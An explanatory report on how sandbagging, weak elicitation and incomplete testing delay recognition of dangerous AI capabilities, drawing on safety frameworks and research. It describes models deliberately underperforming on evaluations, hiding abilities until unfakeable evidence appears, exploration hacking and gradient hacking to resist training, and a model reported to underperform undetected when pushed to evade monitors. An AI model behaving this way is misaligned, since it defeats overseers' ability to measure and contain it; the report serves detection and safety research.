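# How sandbagging and incomplete testing delay the recognition of dangerous AI capabilities

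## How a dangerous capability is recognised, and why recognition can come late

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is an AI system's ability to do something that could lead to severe harm, either because a person misuses it or because the system acts against the wishes of the people running it. Common examples are helping a novice to make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems and automating AI research. Large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, develop such abilities as they train on vast amounts of text and on practice problems, without developers programming them in. Developers find out which abilities a new model has largely by testing it, so a model can have a dangerous capability for some time before anybody knows.

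A capability evaluation is meant to measure the most a model can do on a kind of task. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* compares the model to a student taking an exam. Testers might measure how accurately it answers questions about making biological agents, how well it finds and exploits software flaws, or whether it can copy itself across the internet. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it could act in several ways, such as whether it misleads users or resists being shut down. Capability and propensity can differ. For example, a model may be able to write a working cyberattack but show no tendency to launch one.

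### Capability thresholds

Developers use capability evaluations to decide how carefully to handle a model. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government says stronger precautions are needed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI will not release such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. At that level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it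 does not plan to release the model.

Most large developers have adopted something similar. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, compares twelve company policies and finds capability thresholds in nine of them. Governments have built on the same idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define thresholds and assess whether a model has reached them. Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice agree to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary because a developer may show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Both arrangements leave the developer to set the threshold and run the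 test. Federal testing in the United States is also voluntary, although a bill introduced in November 2026 would make government reviews compulsory for some models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind treats a model as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment if its assessment indicates that the model has reached none of the thresholds. The company reasons that such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. This decision depends on inferring that the model lacks a capability because the assessment did not find it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that if this inference is wrong, a dangerous model can go into use with fewer safeguards than it needs, without its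 users or outside parties understanding the risk.

A developer could avoid the problem by applying its strictest precautions to every model, but these require substantial resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing used for its monitoring at roughly a fifth of the computing being monitored. As a compromise, Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, to warn it if a model might cross a critical level before the next full assessment. This safety margin helps if the measured score is close to the model's real ability, but gives much less protection if the score is far too low, because it may not reach even the alert threshold.

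Deciding that a model has crossed a threshold also takes judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine this, and recommends that developers make a reasoned case for safety.

### The containable period and the recognition delay

The containable period is the time when an AI system is capable enough to be dangerous but external limits on it could still hold. These limits include isolated computers, restricted internet and tool access, monitoring, and the ability to stop a run. The period begins when the system gains the dangerous capability and ends when the system becomes able to get around the limits or people can no longer impose them. Developers cannot directly observe the beginning or the end.

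Four dates matter within this period:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| t₁ | The system gains the capability |
| t₂ | Someone runs a test for it |
| t₃ | A result shows the capability |
| t₄ | Someone acts on the result |

The recognition delay (t₃ − t₁) is the time between a system first having a dangerous capability and the people responsible for it knowing this. It consists of the wait for a first test (t₂ − t₁) and the further wait for a test that shows the capability (t₃ − t₂). If the first test works, the second wait may last only hours or days. If the first test gives a misleadingly low score, the capability goes unrecognised until a later test or an incident in the outside world reveals it. Suppose the containable period lasted twelve months, recognition took five of them and the response took one more. Precautions would then be in force for the remaining six. If recognition took twelve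 months or longer, the period would be over by the time the people responsible knew about the capability.

OpenAI's model Astra is a real case for which most of the dates are known. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. OpenAI introduced stricter security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. In further testing, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack that ran commands on the host computer. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the threshold, as reported in its *Path to Astra* (2026).

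So t₂, t₃ and t₄ all fall within a few days in early August. OpenAI has not established t₁, the point during training when Astra became able to do these things, so nobody can calculate the recognition delay. The delay still had practical effects, because OpenAI extended its monitoring requirement from training runs and evaluations to every use of Astra with tools only after the finding of 7 August. OpenAI also shortened the delay by choosing a cautious standard of proof. It acted when it could no longer rule the capability out, more than three weeks before it announced that Astra had the capability.

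Test schedules affect the wait between t₁ and t₂. Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, and repeats it for later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for safety. It may also run lighter tests in between. An ability that appears midway through training, or during internal use, can go unnoticed until the next check. OpenAI has since tightened its schedule, and a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Late recognition can also delay publication, because some deadlines start only at recognition. Anthropic undertakes to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has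 already analysed in public.

### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

More frequent testing would shorten the wait for a test, but it would not help if the test misses what the model can do. A test can miss a capability because a model can have it without showing it under the prompts used. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability.

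Their example is translating single words from French into English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, because if the model then translates well, it already had the ability and the prompt only brought it out. A prompt that contains a French–English dictionary is not reasonable, because a model that couldn't translate French could answer by looking up the words.

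A capability is *hidden* from someone if a reasonable prompt would bring it out but that person does not know the prompt. A developer can therefore know about a capability that is hidden from an outside auditor. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this to how Volkswagen concealed the true emissions of its cars.

These definitions make it easier to show that a model has a capability than to show that it lacks one. A tester can prove that the capability exists by finding one reasonable prompt that works, but proving its absence would mean establishing that every reasonable prompt fails, and there are far too many to try. Suppose that a model returns nonsense when a tester asks it to translate a list of French words into English, and again when the tester rewords the request in ten different ways. The eleventh wording might still produce perfect translations. On its own, a test result therefore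 establishes only the minimum a model can do. That known minimum tends to rise after the test, because users keep discovering new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training.

The definition of possession is also narrow, because it covers only what people can get from a model by prompting it and leaves out abilities that a little further training would bring out. This omission is serious when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a thief steals them, because whoever holds the weights can train the model further. Google DeepMind acknowledges the related difficulty that other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing the risk.

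### Elicitation

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Seven of the twelve policies that METR compared include a commitment to it, and signatories of the EU's Code must use at least state-of-the-art methods, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records. Careful prompting is the simplest method. Four others come up constantly in the research:

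- A **scaffold** is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. With one, a model that could only describe a cyberattack may be able to try it, read the error messages and try again.
- A **token budget** is the amount of text that a model may read and write during one attempt at a task, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). It serves as a measure of the computing spent, and a model that runs out of budget may fail a task that it could have finished.
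- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** is further training in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The testers need good examples to begin with.
- **Reinforcement learning (RL)** is further training that scores the model's own attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. It can work without good examples, but the model has to produce a good attempt now and then for the training to reward.

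The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test measured and the ability that better elicitation would have shown. Testers do not know its size when the test ends, because measuring it requires the better elicitation they did not do.

### Three explanations for a misleadingly low score

The most ordinary explanation is underelicitation, in which the testers' methods fall short and the model conceals nothing. The testers may have used a poor prompt, left out a tool or set too small a token budget. Sometimes the result depends on a detail that nobody would think to vary. Greenblatt and colleagues, for example, cite earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Because the model is not working against the testers, more effort and better tools should narrow the gap between measured and actual capability.

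Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. It can come from the model's own aims or from a developer's or user's instruction. O'Brien suggests that a model might hold back if it recognises that showing a dangerous skill could lead to closer scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal from use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without the monitors detecting it. Because Astra was told to do this, the result is not evidence about its own aims.

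Training can also produce sandbagging. A dishonest developer could train a model to fail dangerous-capability tests, and researchers do much the same openly when they build password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a set string. An honest developer could get a similar result by accident. Taylor and colleagues describe two routes. In one, the developer tries to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, but the training is too shallow and hides the knowledge without removing it. In the other, the developer trains a model to stop refusing requests, and the model complies but does the work badly without saying so. Neither route requires the model to have a plan, so calling the underperformance "deliberate" means that training built it in, not that the model has a motive.

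Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested. It belongs in this list only as a contributing cause, because awareness alone does not lower a score. A model that recognises a capability evaluation may still do its best, and its score falls only if it also has some reason or trained habit to do worse in tests. Sandbagging can also occur without awareness. For example, a model whose knowledge has been suppressed by shallow unlearning will do badly in both tests and everyday use until someone finds a prompt that brings the knowledge back. How often a model recognises tests is therefore not a measure of how often it sandbags. Awareness threatens propensity evaluations more directly, because a model that knows it is being observed can behave well just for the test.

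## When a test result can set an upper limit on what a model can do

A test score on its own shows only the least that a model can do. Developers also need an upper limit, because releasing a model with light safeguards makes sense only if the model cannot do much more than the tests found. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an early 2025 essay from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from untrustworthy AI systems, sets out what a developer must assume to claim such a limit. It defines a capability evaluation as a test meant to set a numerical upper limit on the model's score on some measure of harm in a particular use.

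### From a test score to a limit on harm

The evaluation has four steps. The developer first chooses a risk metric, which measures the harm it wants to limit, such as the number of backdoors (hidden weaknesses that let an attacker in later) that a model inserts into a company's code each month. The developer then builds a proxy task that resembles the harm or contains easier parts of it, such as programming problems in which the model tries to slip a backdoor past a reviewer. The third step is elicitation, which should raise the model's score on the proxy task to at least the level the model could reach in real use. Finally, the developer extrapolates from the proxy score to the risk metric, here by estimating how many backdoors would get through in a month of ordinary work.

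An error at any step can make the limit too low. If the company's real code is harder to review than the practice problems, the monthly estimate will be too small even after perfect elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a similar example. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but its score may not predict how it does against real targets, which do not come from the set.

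### Standing in for attackers and for the model

One of elicitation's two jobs is what Redwood Research calls human-bounding elicitation, in which testers stand in for people who might misuse the model. The result is a fair upper limit if the testers are at least as capable as those people. Redwood gives the example of a red team (testers who play the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors, which would probably outnumber and outclass the lone terrorists it represents. The red team could not match everyone who experiments with openly available models, but they publish their methods, so it can use them as readily as a terrorist can.

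This comparison works less well for stronger attackers. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a government's hackers may be more skilled than the testers, and that thieves who obtain the weights can work on the model much as the testers did. The result also becomes less reliable over time as better scaffolds and training methods appear. Redwood Research therefore applies its argument only to a fixed model in fixed surroundings, and recommends repeating the evaluation as methods improve. A developer can act on a worse result while it still controls the weights, but it cannot recall published weights.

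In generalization-bounding elicitation, testers try to construct a version of the model that behaves at least as dangerously as the real one might after release, because something in real use may set off dangerous behaviour that the test never did. Counting contractors no longer helps much here, because a model acting on its own aims might use abilities that no evaluator found, as Barnett and Thiergart warn.

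*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a structured argument that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. It considers sandbagging less relevant when the argument covers only misuse. This is reasonable if a model that hides an ability from expert testers would also hide it from criminals. It is less so if the criminals can train the model, or if the model is more likely to use the ability for them than for the testers.

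### Prompting a model that refuses nothing

A developer can try to set the limit by prompting a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to comply with every request, including harmful ones. The method is convenient because one such model can serve for many evaluations. The argument for trusting it has three premises:

1. The developer has listed the plausible ways in which the model might perform below its ability.
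2. Helpful-only training removes most of them.
3. Those that remain are unlikely.

For the first premise, Redwood Research lists sandbagging, a leftover aversion to harmful tasks, and imitation of humans as reasons a model may score below its ability. Imitation can lower a score because a model that learned from human writing may answer as a person would instead of working out the best way to do the task. Suppose testers ask a model to fool a probe, a small program that looks for signs of harmful behaviour in the model's internal activity. The model may write what a puzzled human would write, even if it could have altered that activity. Nobody can prove that such a list is complete. The safety case template includes completeness as an explicit claim, which at least lets a reviewer challenge it by naming something missing.

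The second premise is strongest for behaviour that appears across many tasks. An aversion to harm will probably show up throughout helpful-only training, so a few scattered dangerous requests should be enough to train it away. There are exceptions, such as the model described by Taylor and colleagues that stops refusing but then does the work badly. Sandbagging is the hardest case, because a model could sandbag only on a few strategically important tasks, including the evaluation itself, that helpful-only training never covers. The argument then depends on the third premise, that the model is not sandbagging.

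### What a model needs in order to sandbag

To sandbag on its own initiative, a model needs a motive, a way to recognise which test to underperform on, and control over its score. O'Brien's suggested motive, avoiding scrutiny or withdrawal, applies to a model that secretly pursues its own aims. In *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, a May 2025 essay from Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris and Julian Stastny add that such a model might hold back on safety research that could threaten those aims.

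A model could hide a dangerous ability from testers without being able to tell every test from real use. It could treat every chance to show the ability as a test until it sees evidence that testers could not fake. The researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of the prime factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but testers could not produce them. A model this cautious would also hide the ability in real use until the evidence appeared, which would delay both the harm and the discovery of the ability.

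Control is more demanding because the model has to know roughly how well it could do, choose a lower score, and make believable mistakes. It has to do this consistently in separate runs that share no memory. If the developer reads the model's written reasoning, the model also has to avoid writing the plan down.

In early 2025, Redwood Research judged that models were probably not yet capable of targeted sandbagging. Developers can no longer safely assume this of the strongest models, because Astra could underperform undetected when OpenAI pushed it to. To rule out sandbagging in such a model, a developer must rely more on evidence that it has no motive to sandbag, or on signs that a sandbagging model would find hard to suppress.

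### The sandbagger's dilemma

Two such signs are a lower score than earlier models' results would suggest and an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses. Scores often rise fairly smoothly as developers build larger models, so a sudden shortfall might stand out. Models also tend to do better on easy problems than on hard ones, and a model that fails on purpose may not reproduce this pattern.

If a model sandbags on only a few tasks, its capability profile looks odd. For example, a strong programmer that makes unusually many mistakes in important safety research would attract suspicion. If the model holds back on research in general, its profile looks more natural, but a large team of engineers is working to make it better at research. Their ordinary training may remove the sandbagging even if nobody suspects it.

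The dilemma fails when developers do not know what score to expect. Redwood Research again gives the example of the ability to fool probes, where nobody could say whether a low score was suspicious. Scaling trends are little help with abilities that improve in unpredictable jumps. Ordinary training also stops being a threat if the developer has no other reason to train on the task, which may be true of parts of weapons development.

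A small shortfall is also easier to hide than a large one. Suppose the threshold is 60 points and a model could score 63. The model needs to lose only four points to stay below it, and normal variation between runs could explain a drop of that size. The safety case template suggests setting thresholds conservatively to allow for imperfect elicitation. A threshold of 50 would catch this model unless it scored at least 14 points below its ability.

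### Fine-tuning on the task itself

If a developer cannot show that sandbagging is unlikely, it can try to train the behaviour away. It fine-tunes the model on one set of dangerous tasks and measures it on another. Three premises then support treating the new score as close to the maximum:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it would also underperform on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalises underperformance.
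3. Training removes whatever the signal penalises.

#### Too few tasks, or the wrong ones

Randomly assigning tasks to training and testing supports the first premise when there are many tasks, but with few, the task the model sandbags on may never appear in training. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that sandbags only on colluding with another AI system. If ten dangerous tasks are split evenly between training and testing and one involves collusion, there is a 50% chance that it is in the test set, where training cannot directly affect it. If three of the ten involve collusion, the chance that all three are in the test set is about 8%. Developers rarely have many realistic examples of each dangerous ability, so they must argue directly that the model would sandbag on the training tasks too.

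Developers sometimes make the training tasks different from the test tasks on purpose. If they train a model to misbehave whenever it sees the year 2024, and then test whether it can do this, the training may have taught it the skill. Less similar training tasks reduce this risk, but make it easier for a model to sandbag only on the test.

A model may be able to tell training from testing even when the questions are identical. In supervised fine-tuning, it usually learns from answers that someone else wrote, whereas in the test it continues its own text. A model that can tell the difference could imitate the examples in training and still do badly when it writes its own answers. Developers could splice human passages into the model's answers at irregular points to make the switch harder to predict. They could also watch for a growing gap between how well the model predicts good answers and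 how well it produces them.

#### Weak graders and weak examples

The second premise holds only if people or other models can tell good work from poor, or can supply good work to copy. If graders cannot see that an answer falls short, training does not penalize the model for giving it, and may even teach the model to exploit the graders' mistakes. People can partly compensate by spending a week checking or making something that a model produces in five minutes, so this problem may become severe only when models are far better than people at the task.

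The May essay gives the example of a model fine-tuned on grandmasters' chess moves. If the model still plays worse than a grandmaster, it was probably below that level before the training. If it now plays as well as one, it might have been far better all along, because training it to copy grandmasters doesn't push it to play better than they do. Fine-tuning on demonstrations therefore brings out ability only up to the quality of the examples or the model's ability to imitate them, whichever is lower. It gives the most useful upper limit when the examples are clearly above the danger threshold and the trained model still falls below it.

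The chess case assumes that the model would succeed in roughly the way a person does. A model might fail to copy a human hacker but succeed by breaking the job into steps that suit it better. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts. Some of the best strategies may be impossible for a person to demonstrate or guess, such as a way of hiding messages in ordinary text. Barnett and Thiergart see this as a basic barrier to fine-tuning against sandbagging, because nobody can supply training examples of a kind of software flaw that humans have not discovered.

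#### Whether training removes what it penalises

The case for the third premise is that sandbagging takes an extra step of reasoning, such as "this is an evaluation, so I should do badly". Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors, and dropping that step is a simple change, so it might take few examples. Greenblatt and colleagues found this in some models, which recovered almost as much performance from 4 demonstrations as from 512.

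Sandbagging is harder to remove when it is rare. If a model underperforms on one training task in a thousand, correcting it barely changes the average error, but that task may be the dangerous one. Some abilities may also arise without direct training. A future model that learns from experience over days might generalise to learning over a month, and developers might have no practical way to train it over that long a period.

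Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has concentrated on gradient hacking, in which a model interferes with how training changes it. Supervised training estimates which small changes to the weights would reduce errors. In one speculative scheme, the model contains a check that would make it fail badly if its goal changed. Any small change to the goal would then seem to make performance worse, so training would leave the goal unchanged. The model would need detailed insight into its own workings to do this, and developers might disrupt it by adding noise or training only part of the model. The first Redwood Research essay focuses more on the risk of mundane failures, such as too few examples or examples of the wrong strategy.

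### Exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but a model can resist it by exploration hacking, which means not trying the behaviour that the training would reward.

Redwood Research's May essay describes a hypothetical model that noticed an unknown security flaw in Linux while training on its source code. The developer then trains the model by rewarding it for breaking into a Linux computer. If the model never uses the flaw and its other methods fail, every attempt earns the same low reward. Training then has no successful attempt to reinforce, and the final score makes the model look unable to do the task.

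A model can easily hide a skill during training when it already knows what would succeed and the successful action is so different from its failures that random variation will not produce it. Secret passwords and specific software flaws meet both conditions. A skill made up of many small choices is harder to hide, because a slightly better attempt can earn a slightly higher reward, and reinforcing that attempt can make still better ones more likely.

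A model that does not know the best strategy can still obstruct training. If ten approaches seem plausible, it could pick one arbitrarily and never try the others. This would stop it from learning which is best, but it would not conceal an ability it already had. The difference matters more for an evaluation meant to find existing danger than for a developer who wants a more useful model.

Developers can respond by fine-tuning the model on successful examples before reinforcement learning. They can also suggest a strategy and check that the model seriously tries it, or train several models together and teach all of them whatever one discovers. These measures are least useful for a secret that only the model knows. Demonstrations on other tasks would still help if they made the model stop sandbagging in general, but they might only teach it to behave well on tasks that people can demonstrate.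 Researchers have since trained models to resist reinforcement learning in this way, so models can do it at least when someone trains them to.

### Eliciting an ability or creating one

When a score rises after training, the first test may have missed an ability, or the training may have created it. Only a missed ability adds to the recognition delay, because t₁ then falls before the original test rather than during the new training. The May essay warns that measures against exploration hacking could accidentally teach a model the ability testers wanted to measure.

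The name of the training method does not settle the matter. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's "accessible support" as the behaviours it can practically produce within a given budget for sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours within that range more likely, and creation extends the range. They distinguish four situations:

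| Before training | How a gain could arise | Elicited or created? |
|---|---|---|
| The model often produces the behaviour | Training makes it more reliable | Elicited |
| The model produces it rarely | Training selects and strengthens the rare successes | Elicited |
| Ordinary sampling almost never gets through the steps it requires | Search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps open a path | Created |
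| The behaviour is out of reach | New information or a different learning process brings it within reach | Created |

Large gains can come from rare successes alone. Many forms of reinforcement learning limit how far the trained model may move from the original. In the mathematical ideal of this method, the relative frequency of a success *a* and a failure *b* changes according to

ln(qₐ / q_b) = ln(pₐ / p_b) + (Rₐ − R_b) / β

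Here *p* is a behaviour's probability before training, *q* its probability afterwards and *R* its reward, while a larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Suppose a model produces one working attack for every thousand failures before training. The first term on the right is then about −6.9. If the reward difference divided by β exceeds 6.9, working attacks are more common than failures after training, although the original model could already produce them.

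Testers can check for this by sampling the original model many times, which can reveal underelicitation but cannot rule out concealment. A model that isn't sandbagging and succeeds on average once in a thousand tries has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000. A sandbagging model might never succeed, so a later gain would look like a new ability even if the model could do the task all along.

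Another approach measures how much the model had to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, begin with how unexpected each correct training answer is to the model just before it learns from that answer. They measure this in bits, and a confident correct prediction costs almost none. They add up these values and subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

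EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

Here ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the values for the *n* training answers, L is the finished model's average on new examples, and excess description length (EDL) estimates how much generally useful information the model learned.

Suppose two models each start at 2 bits per answer and finish at 0.5 after training on 100 examples. One reaches 0.5 after two examples, which gives an EDL of 3 bits. The other improves steadily over all 100, which gives about 75 bits. The models' scores match both before and after training, but the first model's quick improvement suggests that it already had the ability.

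A few bits of information can be enough to teach a model which of its existing skills to use. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example could show which kind of answer the questioner wants. *Bits That Count* (2026) found that a few bits in a single example can often unlock much of a model's maximum performance when the ability is already present. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) could close up to half of a performance gap.

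Rapid improvement is evidence that the first test missed an ability, but showing that the model hid it deliberately requires separate evidence. The model may instead have just learned the required answer format, which is why Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. Taylor and colleagues found that one correct demonstration restored the full performance of sandbagging models, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too.

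### What argument alone cannot settle

The premises don't specify how many demonstrations are enough, how weak they can be, or how often training on one task stops sandbagging on another. Redwood Research's first essay proposes measuring these by building models that underperform in a known way, applying the elicitation method, and checking whether it recovers their full ability. If the method worked on several kinds of underperformance, that would support using it on a model whose ability is unknown.

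That inference is weaker if a model that learned to sandbag on its own does so by a different mechanism from the ones researchers built in. The experiments also require an ability that researchers can already observe, so that they have a known score to compare with the recovered one. Resistance to training is also hard to test, because a model able to interfere with its training might also conceal that skill. To find out whether it has the skill, researchers would first need an elicitation method that works on a model trying to defeat it.

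## How much testers miss when the model is hiding nothing

Underelicitation is easier to study than concealment, because testers can measure it by running the same model on the same tasks twice. The first run uses ordinary methods, and the second adds more computing power, better tools or further training. Any rise in the score is a minimum estimate of how much the first run missed, since better methods might raise the score further.

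In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after the main training to raise a model's ability, such as teaching it to use a web browser or picking the best of several answers. They compared the techniques by estimating how much more computing the main training would have needed to raise the score by the same amount. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than five times as much computing, and some to more than twenty times, although fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much computing as the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, but later researchers have measured such gains directly on much stronger models.

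### Giving models more room to work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one of the broadest of these comparisons. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The researchers ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also included AISI's earlier results for ten models on 71 hacking puzzles and five models on a long simulated attack on a company network.

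They changed the usual test in three ways. They gave each attempt between 5 and 100 million tokens, roughly 10 to 1,000 times the common defaults. They also used context compaction, which lets an attempt continue past the amount of text the model can take in at once. On the five main benchmarks, when the record of the model's work passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary. Finally, they let a model submit up to 999 answers to a task, but ended the run if it gave equivalent answers three times in a row.

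On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at every task. In five of them it learned after each submission whether the answer was right, and in the other five it learned only that its answer had been saved. Averaged over both conditions, the larger budgets helped a great deal on two benchmarks and very little on the other three:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Expanded budget (tokens) | Gain in points, with spread across models |
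|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

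The gains behind the two large averages differ widely between models, with spreads almost as large as the averages themselves. The FrontierMath figure is also fragile because the researchers used only twelve of the benchmark's problems, so a gain of 12 points amounts to between one and two more problems solved.

McFadyen and colleagues measured the small gains on the software benchmarks from the top of a wide range of usual budgets, so a tester working at the bottom of that range would have missed much more. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget grows from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Because the gains from the top of the range were small, the existing software tests with the largest budgets come close to what this method can draw out, but readers often cannot tell which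 tests those are. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token limit. Academic papers have similar omissions, and *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21% of full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the model's reasoning mode was on.

Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Even without feedback, the researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was right, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. Some of the extra ability is therefore useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer among several.

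### Reading a cumulative success curve

A cumulative success curve plots the share of attempts that succeed within a given number of tokens. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task, each with a budget of 10 million tokens. One attempt succeeds after 400,000 tokens, another after 3 million and a third after 8 million, while the other two fail. The curve is at 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. A tester who stopped every attempt at 1 million tokens would report a success rate of 20% instead of 60%.

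In general, the height of the curve at *t* tokens is

S(t) = (1/N) × [s₁·1(κ₁ ≤ t) + … + s_N·1(κ_N ≤ t)]

Here N is the number of attempts, *s* is an attempt's final score, and κ is the number of tokens the attempt had used when it first reached that score. The term 1(κ ≤ t) equals 1 if the attempt reached that score within *t* tokens, and 0 otherwise.

To judge whether a curve was still rising when the budget ran out, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget:

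g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

This gives g, the growth in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. In the example, the curve rises 20 points between 5 and 10 million tokens, so g is about 66. They called growth weak if g was below 1.

By this measure, all ten models were still improving on the hacking puzzles at the cap of 50 million tokens. But the bar is low, since a model could clear it with just two successes in the second half of the token budget, out of 355 attempts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives a better idea of the size of the effect. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points.

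A model may have undiscovered ability even when a larger budget no longer raises its score. When models received no feedback, at least 92% of attempts on every main benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept repeating itself. A larger budget could not have helped those attempts, but starting again sometimes could. On HealthBench, the researchers compared one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that shared the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any attempt scored above a fixed mark. The success rate was 50% with one attempt and 78% with ten, although making attempts longer had added almost nothing.

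A model can also get stuck before it reaches the part of a task that testers care about. AISI found that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network on the way, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

Limits on time can have the same effect as limits on tokens. *AutoDataBench* (2026) reports a test in which an agent had to write new tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. The agent did poorly in 45 minutes, so the researchers gave it 180 to find out whether it lacked the ability or the time. Its scores rose, most on the group of tasks where it had been weakest. The agent could learn how hard a draft was only by running the other model on it, and the shorter limit left too little time to do that and adjust the draft.

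### Longer tasks and newer models

A fixed token budget cuts off long tasks first. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared how long a skilled person needs to solve each task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. Token use scaled as human time to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. The simulated company attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

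This relation is only a rough guide for setting token budgets. Individual tasks vary widely around the trend, which excludes tasks that no agent has solved. AISI also offers a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week, which rises faster than the fitted power law predicts. Even so, the need for more tokens on longer tasks matters for dangerous capabilities, because a complete attack on a network has many steps, and a model tested with a small budget can seem able to do each step but unable to combine them.

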